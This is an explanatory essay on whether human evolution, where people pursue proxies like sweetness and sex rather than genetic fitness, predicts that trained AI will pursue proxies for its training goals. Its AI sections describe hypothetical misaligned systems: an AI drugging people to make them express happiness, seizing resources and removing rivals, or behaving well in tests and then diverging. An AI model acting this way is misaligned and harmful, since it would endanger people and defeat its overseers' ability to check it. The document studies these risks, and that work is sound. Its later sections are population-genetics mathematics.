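# Human evolution as an analogy for how values and intelligence relate

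## The argument from evolution and its versions

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. It gave humans a sex drive, and for nearly all of human history that drive led to children. Contraception now lets people have the pleasure and intimacy of sex without pregnancy, and few who use it feel that they have missed the purpose of sex. Reproduction is often not their goal, even though they descend from a very long line of organisms that reproduced.

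Many writers on artificial intelligence see human evolution as a warning. Developers also make AI systems by a process that reinforces whatever scores well. If selection for reproduction did not produce minds that want above all to reproduce, then training an AI to be helpful might not produce a mind that wants to help. This inference, from humans not pursuing genetic fitness to AIs not pursuing what they are trained for, is called the argument from evolution. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the control of advanced AI for two decades. Some critics think the comparison is weak evidence about AI, and others think it supports the opposite conclusion.

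### Terms and premises

The *fitness* of an organism or gene variant is its expected reproductive success, usually measured relative to its rivals. *Inclusive fitness* is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through both its own offspring and its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related to it. On average, a woman's niece carries half as many of her genes as her own child would, so helping to raise one extra niece counts for half an extra child. Writers on AI usually mean inclusive fitness even when they just write "fitness".

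Evolution and an AI training run are both *outer processes*, which select or adjust a system. The resulting system is the *inner learner*, which then learns and acts on its own. A human brain, for example, learns a language and plans a career within one lifetime, while the genes that built it stay the same. A *proxy* is something an inner learner pursues that correlated with success under the outer process but is not that success itself, as sweetness correlated with nourishment. *Misalignment* is a difference between what a system pursues and what it was selected, trained or intended to pursue. It often stays hidden until a *distribution shift*, when the system acts in circumstances different from those that shaped it.

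For AI, the usual outer process is *gradient descent*, which makes repeated small changes to a neural network's internal numbers to reduce a measured error. These numbers, called weights, determine how the network turns an input into an output, and a large network has billions of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the weights start out random. After each example, the training program changes every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the network reliably gives intelligent outputs, though nobody has written a goal into it at any stage.

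With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human beings by one standard, inclusive fitness.
2. The brains that resulted do not pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue proxies for it, such as food, sex, status and the company of children.
3. In ancestral conditions the proxies and fitness went together. Human intelligence then changed the conditions, and where the two came apart, people stayed with the proxies.
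4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it adjusts a system according to how well the system performs, and does not directly set what the system wants.
5. So a highly capable AI will pursue proxies for its training target, and will go on pursuing them where they lead away from what its developers wanted.
6. An AI far more capable than people, with goals of that kind, would leave people dead or powerless.

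Much of the disagreement is over the word "will" in step 5, which some authors would replace with "may". Step 6 is a separate claim about power and resources, and facts about contraception have almost no bearing on it.

Step 5 also relies on an idea missing from the list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. If the thesis were false, and intelligence by itself drew minds towards good aims, a clever enough AI might outgrow any odd goals left by its training. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, relies on the thesis to conclude that AIs "are not automatically nice". But the thesis covers only which minds could exist. The argument from evolution is meant to provide evidence, from a case that has already happened, about which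 minds a training run is likely to produce.

### From taste buds to superintelligence

The biological part of the argument predates its use for AI. In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the longer passage, in which they explain that natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and tailor its behaviour accordingly. An animal therefore acts through mechanisms that helped its ancestors, whether or not they help it now.

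Yudkowsky (2007) starts from their sentence in a short essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, he writes, sugar and fat were the scarcest and most critical foods, and human taste buds steered people towards them. The taste buds are the same today, but a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky does not discuss AI in the essay. He warns against reading a maker's purpose into the thing made. A screwdriver, for example, does not reshape itself to fit the wrong screw, because its purpose exists only in the designer's head. In a companion essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asks why brains that can work out how an act affects reproduction should have any motive except inclusive fitness. Part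 of his answer is that humans have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the comparison its standard technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the outer process a "base optimizer". A "mesa-optimizer" is an inner learner that searches through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense, although a human optimized it to keep water in. Most plants aren't either, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains do search, so they can do things that are entirely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers or deciding to have no children.

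Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two levels as one maximization inside another:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for its policy, meaning the way it acts. O_base is the objective used in training and O_mesa the objective inside the network. The training score depends only on the policy, so two networks that behave alike in training get the same score, however different their internal objectives. For example, suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a door, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects.

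The same paper distinguishes *outer alignment*, the match between the training objective and what the programmers intend, from *inner alignment*, the match between the training objective and the objective the network ends up with. The argument from evolution is about inner alignment. According to this argument, even a perfectly chosen training objective might not become the system's goal.

In 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison to make a forecast, and in 2025 they made it central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book's leading example is sweeteners. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but the preference that spread was for the taste of sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. On this view, developers are in a similar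 position because they cannot insert a wish to help people and can only reward outputs that people approve of. AI Frontiers gives two ways this could go wrong once a system has more power than it had in training. The AI might find that drugging people is the surest way to make them express happiness. Or it might have some stranger preference that, when fully satisfied, is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The book also uses the peacock's tail, a burden that nobody could have foreseen from the rules of selection, to suggest that the goals of a trained mind will be hard to predict.

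The argument does not require an AI to have feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in a Lawfare review, say that a chess program "wants" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

### Possible, to be expected, or catastrophic

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to support the modest conclusion that such a mismatch is possible. In a footnote they say that they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, which needs only one case. A contributor to the online discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* uses it similarly, saying that evolution is a perfectly fine example of the general point that a model trained on some reward need not have that reward as its goal, and that anyone who dislikes the example can pick another.

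The 2019 paper does give reasons to think mismatches are likely, but they come from machine learning. When many objectives fit the training data equally well, most networks that score well will have an objective other than the intended one. Refuting the comparison with evolution would not affect this reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect a mismatch. *AGI Ruin* gives two reasons. In the only known case of an outer process creating general intelligence, optimizing for even a very exact and simple target failed to produce minds that pursue it, and Yudkowsky thinks there are deep theoretical reasons for the same to happen again. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent works differently from selection, and answers that people who raise it are giving more weight to cases that produced no general intelligence. Much then depends on whether a single case deserves that much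 weight. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its views, reaches the same conclusion but concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. It argues that both still find minimally workable solutions first and build on them bit by bit.

*The Problem* argues for its claim of catastrophe in a separate section that draws little on biology. A chess program captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates its opponent. Similarly, a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would gain from acquiring resources and removing rivals, and people need those resources and could build a rival. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene. A reader could accept the points about condoms and ice cream and still reject that figure, for instance because they expect the mismatches to be small or developers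 to catch them in time.

Soares himself has asked people to keep such claims separate. One, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not literally maximize inclusive fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. To support this, he imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that finds safe places with plenty of food by calculation, and to adjust your attractiveness so that you lose nothing with potential mates. Soares would refuse this offer, though a fitness maximizer would accept it. He grants that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since evolution would probably have found it already.

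Soares's other claim is that an AI whose objectives included goodness in the way human values include fitness would not make a good future. He calls this more controversial and argues for it separately. A natural objection is that people love their children, which seems close enough to what selection favoured, so an AI might end up similarly close to kindness. The book's online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, replies with a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents almost everywhere would come to accept it, and conclude that parents care about the child and not the genes. They fear that a capable AI would likewise invent ways to satisfy its objectives without being friendly, just as birth control and children without DNA would satisfy human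 desires without serving genetic fitness. Their reply rests on a guess about how parents would react to a technology that does not exist.

### Values and the jump in capability

Another claim is often made alongside the one about values. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not. Self-improvement may contribute but is not necessary, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

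Soares predicts that capability will at some stage advance abruptly. His evidence is that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers, and that with their machines they far surpass every other animal in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. He also predicts that goals will not keep pace with capability. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they could not do either for the sake of fitness because they cannot reason about it. Humans can reason about fitness but still did not adopt it as an aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

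Both authors argue that abilities carry over to new settings when goals do not because reality corrects only false beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions whatever its holder wants, so very different kinds of training push a mind towards the same accurate ways of thinking. A goal that scored perfectly in training but differs from the intended one elsewhere is not corrected in this way.

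Either prediction could be true without the other. Goals might drift from their target slowly as abilities grew, giving developers years of visible trouble to learn from, or an AI might quickly become far more capable and still have the right goals. Together, the two predictions make safety testing look unreliable. *AGI Ruin* gives a rough chronology in which farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human ascent and did not immediately break the link between behaviour and fitness. Contraception and much other technology came later, in a single burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. On that account, tests of early humans would have given little warning. Soares draws the same conclusion about AI and does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He admits that this means people who doubt him now will probably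 go on doubting until it is too late.

Soares states the claim about the jump more than he defends it. He lists the usual replies, including that natural selection is an unintelligent optimizer and that culture, not the brain, gave humans their lead, but declines to argue further. Steven Byrnes reworks the analogy in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and finds reasons for both reassurance and concern. He also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

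### What the argument depends on

The familiar examples don't settle whether natural selection increases any one quantity, or whether it is the kind of process that can have a target for people to miss. They also leave open why it gave brains proxies, whether the same cause would operate on a neural network, and whether human values are definite enough to compare with fitness. The observation that started the argument, that people have departed from fitness, is itself disputed. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* repeats the usual moral but then finds humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection, while *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and calls the species an enormous success. If people have departed from fitness, it is still unclear whether intelligence was the cause and whether more intelligent people therefore depart further.

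Applying the argument to AI also requires a separate defence of the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes selective breeding as a closer match. Even if gradient descent does resemble natural selection, it is unclear how much the history of one species can reveal about very different kinds of minds.

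## What natural selection increases

The argument from evolution begins with the premise that natural selection shaped humans by one standard, inclusive fitness. The mathematics of selection only partly supports this premise. Selection makes some gene variants more common relative to rival variants, but it does not reliably make organisms more fertile, populations larger or DNA more plentiful.

### The Price equation

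The most general description of selection comes from George Price, who published it in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by comparing a population of ancestors with a population of descendants. The ancestors fall into types, numbered by i, and the symbols are these:

- q_i is the share of the ancestors who belong to type i.
- q_i′ is the share of the descendants who come from type-i ancestors, whatever those descendants are like themselves.
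- w_i is the fitness of type i, here the number of descendants per ancestor, and w̄ is its average over the population. It follows that q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄.
- z_i is any measurable property of type i, such as height or the frequency of a gene. z_i′ is the average of that property among the descendants of type i, and Δz_i is the difference z_i′ − z_i.

The average of the property is z̄ = Σ q_i z_i among the ancestors and z̄′ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ among the descendants. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

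Δz̄ = Σ (Δq_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (Δz_i)

or, in the statistical notation that most biologists use,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the part of the change that comes from selection. It is positive when types with more of the property leave more descendants. The term E(w Δz), where E is an average over the ancestors, contains everything else that makes descendants differ from their ancestors, including mutation and changes in the food supply.

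In an example from Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument from evolution, a breeder selects peppered moths for light colour, which depends on a single gene with a light and a dark variant. Each moth carries two copies of the gene. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, so 120 of the 200 copies are light, a frequency of 0.6. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, along with 75 percent of the mixed group and 50 percent of those with two dark copies. That leaves 80 moths (36, 36 and 8) with 160 copies, of which 108 are light, so the frequency rises to 0.675.

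The Price equation gives the same answer. Let z be the fraction of light copies in a moth (1, 0.5 or 0) and w its chance of breeding (1, 0.75 or 0.5). The average of w is 0.8 and the average of z is 0.6. The average of w times z is 0.54, so the covariance is 0.54 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing by 0.8 gives a rise of 0.075. The equation's other term is zero because moths, on average, pass on their copies in the proportions they carry them in.

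The equation follows from its definitions, so it cannot be false, and some biologists criticize it for this. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Other critics compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank thinks he was the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, and he meant no insult, since much of mathematics consists of rewriting a quantity in a more useful form. But because the equation applies equally to birds eating moths and to a breeder choosing them, and to any measurable property, it cannot show by itself that selection has fitness as its standard.

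### Hamilton's rule

A gene can also spread by making its carrier help relatives who carry the same gene. W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that selection favours such help when

rb > c

where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the genetic relatedness between them. For full siblings r is one half. A gene that leads an animal to give up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more will spread, because half of three is more than one. If the sister can raise only one more, it will not.

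The rule follows from the Price equation. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* starts with a gene for some social action and assumes no mutation, which leaves Δp = Cov(w_i, p_i)/w̄, where p is the gene's frequency in the population and p_i its frequency within individual i. Now suppose that an individual's fitness depends on its own genes and on those of its social partners:

w_i = α − c p_i + b x_i + e_i

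Here α is a baseline, x_i is the average frequency of the gene in the partners of individual i, and e_i is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Putting this into the covariance gives

Δp = (rb − c) Var(p)/w̄

with r equal to Cov(p, x)/Var(p). The variance and the average fitness are both positive, so the gene spreads exactly when rb is greater than c. Relatedness in this derivation is a statistical association, a measure of how far carriers of the gene tend to have partners who carry it too. Family ties are the usual reason for it.

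Biologists disagree sharply about how general the rule is. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, quotes one view that it "almost never holds" and another that it is as general as natural selection itself. The classical rule works, in van Veelen's account, when costs and benefits simply add up. If help is worth more between two helpers, the condition becomes

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

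where b₀₁ is the ordinary benefit, weighted by ordinary relatedness r₀₁ = r, and b₁₁ is the extra benefit when both partners help. The weight on that extra benefit, r₁₁, equals (1 − r)p̄ + r, where p̄ is the average frequency of the gene, so it grows as helpers become common. To take invented numbers, let r be 0.5, b₀₁ be 1, b₁₁ be 2 and c be 1.6. The left side then comes to 1.5 + p̄. Selection works against the helping gene while its frequency is below 0.1 and in its favour above that, although nothing about the act itself has changed.

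Van Veelen's answer to the dispute is that many versions of the rule are true of every population. Even a version that ignores social partners gives the correct direction of selection. But a version's coefficients are meaningful only if they match the way fitness depends on behaviour. A typical sign of a mismatch is that a supposedly constant cost or benefit shifts as the population changes. So "inclusive fitness" is a simple sum, with a fixed weight for each relative, only when fitness effects are additive. In other cases, a gene's success still depends on how it fares against its rivals, but no fixed weighting of one's own children against a sister's children expresses this.

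### Fisher's theorem and its conditions

In 1930 Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in a population's mean fitness with its additive genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seems to guarantee that selection makes populations ever fitter. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, writes it for separate generations as

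Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄

W̄ is mean fitness, and Δ_F W̄ is a special kind of change in it, explained below. Each gene variant has an "average effect" β, with the values chosen so that the sum β_i + β_j comes as close as possible to the fitness of an individual with variants i and j. The additive variance σ²_A is the variance of these sums across the population.

For Sotala's moths, the light variant has an average effect of 0.5 and the dark one 0.25. Adding the effects of a moth's two variants gives 1, 0.75 or 0.5, exactly the three chances of breeding. The variance of these sums is 0.03, and dividing it by the mean of 0.8 gives a predicted increase of 0.0375. If the chosen moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule to their offspring, mean fitness in the next generation is 0.8375, exactly as predicted.

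It is exact because the example meets demanding conditions. According to Birch, mean fitness reliably rises in models with a single gene, random mating, selection only through differences in survival, and fitness that does not depend on how common each variant is. If any one of these conditions fails, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which selection drives mean fitness down. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a variant that did well alongside its parent's other genes may do badly in the offspring. Even with a single gene, many individuals can fall short of the best available type. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria but two copies cause severe anaemia, so the population keeps both variants of the gene and continues to produce children with the worse combinations.

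Price rescued the theorem in 1972 by reading it as a claim about a partial change. Δ_F W̄ is the change in mean fitness that would follow from the new gene frequencies if every average effect kept its old value:

Δ_F W̄ = 2 Σ (P_i′ − P_i) β_i

P_i is the frequency of variant i before selection and P_i′ its frequency afterwards. In this form the theorem holds for almost any population, but the total change in fitness may be quite different. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives a formula for the total by adding terms for a deteriorating environment, crowding, new mutations, and selection that favours intermediate values of a trait. Fisher expected gains and losses roughly to cancel. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, he supposes that species generally reach the level of adaptation at which the environment gets worse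 about as fast as selection improves them. He thinks the evolution of other species probably contributes more to this worsening than the climate does.

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, regards the partial change as the interesting one because it isolates the effect of selection, which is always in the direction of higher fitness. Birch disagrees because selection changes gene frequencies, which often changes the average effects, so selection itself causes some of the change that the theorem sets aside. Where genes interact, selection cannot act without altering the genic environment, even though the theorem can be described as covering selection "in a constant genic environment". Gardner and Birch disagree about which effects to credit to selection, but both accept that a population's mean fitness can fall when selection is the only process at work.

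### How selection can make a population worse off

The simplest way for this to happen is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is. Sotala takes two cases from an evolutionary biology textbook. In one, a population of bushes puts most of its energy into fruit. A few bushes then evolve trunks, which take energy to grow but let them shade their neighbours and get more of the light and water. The neighbours weaken and die, and the trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, the trees shade one another, and each bears less fruit than the original bushes did.

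The other case involves bacteria that make a toxin together with an antidote. When such bacteria are rare, they gain more from killing their competitors than they lose by making both chemicals. Once they have taken over, no competitors are left for the toxin to kill, so strains that save energy by making only the antidote do better. Once the toxin is gone, the antidote is a waste of energy too, and selection removes it. The population is then defenceless, so a strain that makes both chemicals can invade again.

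Every step in these stories benefits the organisms that take it, given what their neighbours are doing. Birch compares such outcomes to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where each player makes the best reply to the others. A tree that grew no trunk would do worse, even though all the trees would bear more fruit if none had trunks. An organism may therefore maximize its fitness, given what the others are doing, in a population whose mean fitness is low or even at a minimum.

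### Relative frequency or total number

Commenters argued at length about this distinction under Jacob Cannell's post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which measures evolutionary success by the number of gene copies. The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency, and described two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes all members of the species reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but every copy of B makes all members reproduce slightly more. TekhneMakre claimed that A takes over, whether or not the species survives, and that B disappears.

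TekhneMakre gave no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let p be the frequency of A, and suppose that each individual has a single parent and so a single copy of the gene. Non-carriers leave 1.1 − 0.3p offspring on average, and carriers leave 5 percent more. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 percent in every generation, whether the population is growing or shrinking. For A to rise from 1 percent to 99 percent, that ratio must increase by a factor of 9,801, which takes about 188 generations.

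| Frequency of A | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.097 | 1.152 | 1.098 |
| 40% | 0.980 | 1.029 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 0.803 | 0.843 | 0.843 |

The population grows at first, then begins to shrink after about 86 generations, when A's frequency passes about 0.4. A keeps spreading at the same rate. When A reaches 99 percent, the population is about 500 times smaller than at the start and is shrinking by nearly a sixth each generation. A's relative frequency has risen, but the number of copies has fallen to about a fifth of what it was when A was rare.

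Cannell cited cases like this as a reason to reject relative frequency as the measure. A gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, and was present in all ten, would score perfectly. But this shows only that relative frequency is a poor measure of how well a species is doing. The question was what selection among the members of a species increases, and on that question the arithmetic supports TekhneMakre. A's effect on the total does not slow A's rise, because carriers and non-carriers suffer it equally.

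Cannell's better point is that selection also occurs between groups. Populations divide into local groups with limited exchange of genes, and a group full of A may die out while its neighbours flourish. That would work against A, but how strongly depends on how much selection occurs within groups. Gardner shows that Fisher's theorem applies to the fitness of whole groups if and only if there is no selection within them. The Portuguese man-of-war, a colony of genetically identical units that looks like a single jellyfish, comes close to meeting this condition. Most animal groups do not, because their members differ genetically and compete.

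TekhneMakre also concedes that when a species has room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring a larger number of gene copies, until the species fills its niche and one variant can gain only at another's expense. This is true of genes that mainly benefit their carriers, such as one for digesting a new food. But gene B still loses to gene A in the illustration, even though nothing there limits the size of the population.

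According to Gardner, the geneticists who showed that population fitness can fall were refuting the idea that adaptation works "for the good of the species", not the idea that it favours fitter individuals. The argument from evolution needs only the second idea. But if it relies on that idea, neither its defenders nor critics such as Cannell can use the size of the human population to show how well evolution did by its own standard.

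### A standard or a measurement

Sotala doubts that selection is even for relative fitness. Suppose each of the 80 breeding moths contributes 100 eggs or sperm. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths. It would be strange to conclude that the breeder was trying to increase fitness, since whatever a breeder selects for has the highest fitness by definition. Birds that ate the darker moths could produce the same figures.

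Sotala concludes that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it acts but is not its target. The traits it favours also change. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factory soot made dark ones harder for birds to see, and they became light again when the pollution cleared. This casts doubt on the claim that selection optimized moths, or people, for a single thing.

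The sums are the same for the breeder and the birds, but the order of cause and effect differs. The breeder decides on lightness, and light moths have more offspring as a result. In a sooty town, dark moths become common without anyone deciding on darkness, because they survive better there. They would not if the soot were white. Survival and reproduction explain which colour spreads in both periods, while a list of favoured colours does not explain why the favoured colour changed.

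A criterion can stay the same while the traits that meet it change. Early in its training, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, might earn rewards for a crude trick that beats weak opponents. Once its opponents know the defence, the trick earns nothing, although the definition of winning hasn't changed. Sotala objects that selection sometimes reverses itself completely, as it does with the bacterial toxin, and compares this to rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and then for losing. But in this comparison, winning corresponds to leaving more descendants than one's rivals. The toxin corresponds to a tactic, and opposite tactics can win against different opponents.

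Sotala's charge of circularity applies only if fitness means the number of offspring an organism actually had, because the fittest variants then spread by definition. If fitness means the number an organism could expect to have, given its traits and surroundings, then the claim that the fittest variants spread is a prediction. It can fail by chance, since even a well-camouflaged moth may die in a storm.

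*Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch, 2019) distinguishes between using fitness to predict changes in gene frequency and using it as a criterion for whether a trait has improved. Sotala's calculation uses fitness for bookkeeping, which is close to prediction, and the same figures would fit any goal a breeder might have. The argument from evolution depends on the second use. The example of the moths in sooty towns suggests a modest criterion, which is that a trait does better than the alternatives now present. This criterion does not describe a final state that selection is working towards, and whether it counts as a goal depends on whether a process without foresight can have goals.

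### Inherited traits or DNA molecules

Biologists use the word "gene" both for a unit of heredity (a "Mendelian gene", after Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics) and for a stretch of DNA, so a "copy" of a gene can mean two things. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post from January 2026, argues that selection works on Mendelian genes and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares's book of treating the spread of a particular molecule as evolution's goal. DNA takes up a tiny part of an animal's resources, so if selection favored more copies of the molecule, an animal could easily make more by storing several extra copies of its genome in every cell. Animals generally don't do this, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei, which contain their DNA. Extra molecules that never reach a new organism don't make the inherited trait more common.

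The post describes exceptions such as transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome and can multiply without benefiting the organism. Like viruses, they lie somewhere between a unit of heredity and a molecule that simply replicates. One commenter agrees that selection does not favour an organism for releasing its DNA into its surroundings, except in the special case where those surroundings help the DNA produce more such organisms.

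Selection increases heritable differences passed down by descent, so "trait" is not quite the right word either. If two families have blue eyes because of different mutations, the success of one family does not spread the other's mutation. *The Strategic Gene* (Haig 2012) similarly describes genes as "determinants of difference", whose effects exist only relative to some alternative. The Price equation also counts descendants by their ancestry, regardless of what they are made of.

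Yudkowsky and Soares use a hypothetical treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other machinery to argue that parents care about the child and not the genes. If the new machinery carries the same hereditary information and passes it on to grandchildren, the parents have lost nothing that selection favoured. If it carries none of that information, their line of inheritance ends, and the example supports the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to specify which treatment they mean.

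We may be unable to tell from past evolution which reading is correct. A commenter under Cannell's post points out that the history of life would look the same whether evolution rewarded only copies of DNA molecules, also rewarded DNA in accurate computer simulations, or rewarded anything that works like DNA, whatever its chemistry. Until now, success by one of these standards has always meant success by the others. If people one day moved their minds and hereditary information into computers, the outcome would be a total failure by the first standard and might be an enormous success by another.

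## Whether evolution can be treated as a designer

Biologists often write as if evolution had purposes. They say that hearts are for pumping blood and that a cactus has spines to keep animals from eating it. This way of thinking can lead to discoveries. William Harvey told Robert Boyle that he first thought of the circulation of the blood when he noticed the valves in the veins and could not believe that nature had put so many there without a design. A biologist who does not believe in a designer can still reason as Harvey did, because selection tends to preserve structures that do something useful.

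The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this language for decades. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. In Dennett's view, getting more food is the reason for the behaviour, even though the chick does not know it and no mind ever thought of it. He called such reasons "free-floating rationales". To find them, he advised treating the animal as a rational agent and asking what it would be sensible for it to do. He also wrote freely about the intentions of "Mother Nature".

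The argument from evolution relies more heavily on this language than Harvey did. The claim that evolution tried to build fitness maximizers and got people instead describes a failure, and a process can fail at something only if it had an aim.

### The organism as agent and selection as agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of speaking that biologists tend to mix. One treats an organism as an agent, as when a cactus is said to "want" to survive and to grow spines as its strategy. The other treats selection as an agent that compares the available variants and picks the best. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in treating organisms as agents but often go too far in treating selection as one.

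Okasha names three kinds of fact that can justify treating an organism as an agent, none of which requires a mind. Its behaviour may be directed at a goal, it may respond flexibly to its circumstances, or it may have adaptations, which are traits that raise fitness and evolved for that reason. But the organism must also have what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits must have evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's own fitness.

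Selection fits the model of a rational chooser less well. Someone choosing between two jobs can rank them, and making the choice does not normally change the ranking, but selection often changes how types rank, as when bacteria that make a toxin become so common that the toxin stops being useful. Selection can also fail to produce the best available type even when nothing else interferes. Okasha concludes that no theorem guarantees good design, and that the belief in widespread adaptation "must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

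This poses a difficulty for the argument from evolution, which depends on selection having had an aim. The argument also depends on people not wanting fitness above all, which is consistent with Okasha's view. A biologist can treat an organism as an agent to explain its evolved traits without supposing that it desires fitness or anything else.

### Grafen's attempt at a proof

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify mathematically the idea that organisms can be treated as agents. Field biologists have assumed since the 1970s that organisms act roughly as if maximizing fitness, while most mathematical geneticists have denied that selection maximizes anything useful. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen 2008) argues that the two groups mean different things. The geneticists' results are about the mean fitness of a population, while the field biologists were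 talking about what an individual animal does with the options it has.

Grafen writes the individual's problem in a form that he takes from economics:

maximize f(φ) over φ ∈ Φ

Φ is the set of phenotypes (bodily forms or behaviours) open to the organism, and f(φ) is the success that phenotype φ brings. Suppose a bird can lay three, four or five eggs, and an average of 2.4, 2.8 or 2.5 chicks survive, respectively. The solution is then to lay four eggs. Writing out the problem lets us discuss it without assuming that real birds solve it.

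He then uses two conditions to connect this problem to changes in gene frequency. A population has no "scope for selection" if the average of every heritable score that could be assigned to its members would stay the same in the next generation. It has no "potential for selection" if no phenotype in Φ would spread after one individual adopted it. Grafen proves that both conditions hold exactly when every individual is doing the best it can. He had already extended this kind of result to social behaviour in 2006, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize.

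The proof is sound, but it does not show that populations reach this state or stay there. Birch discusses a population in which every individual carries one copy each of variants A and B, the combination that produces the best phenotype. Both of Grafen's conditions hold. But if the individuals mate at random, a quarter of their offspring will have two copies of A and a quarter will have two copies of B, so half of the next generation will have a worse phenotype than their parents. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases.

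Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, argue that Grafen's theorems would still be true in a world where genetic obstacles constantly prevented good design. Field biologists assume that selection, left to itself, leads to well-designed organisms. The theorems do not justify that assumption, though the success of the biologists' research may.

Levin and Grafen (2019) offer a later, more modest defence in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. They accept that when two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one, it is unclear how much of the surplus belongs in each hunter's inclusive fitness. They still recommend the concept because it helps field biologists decide what to measure and usually gives testable predictions.

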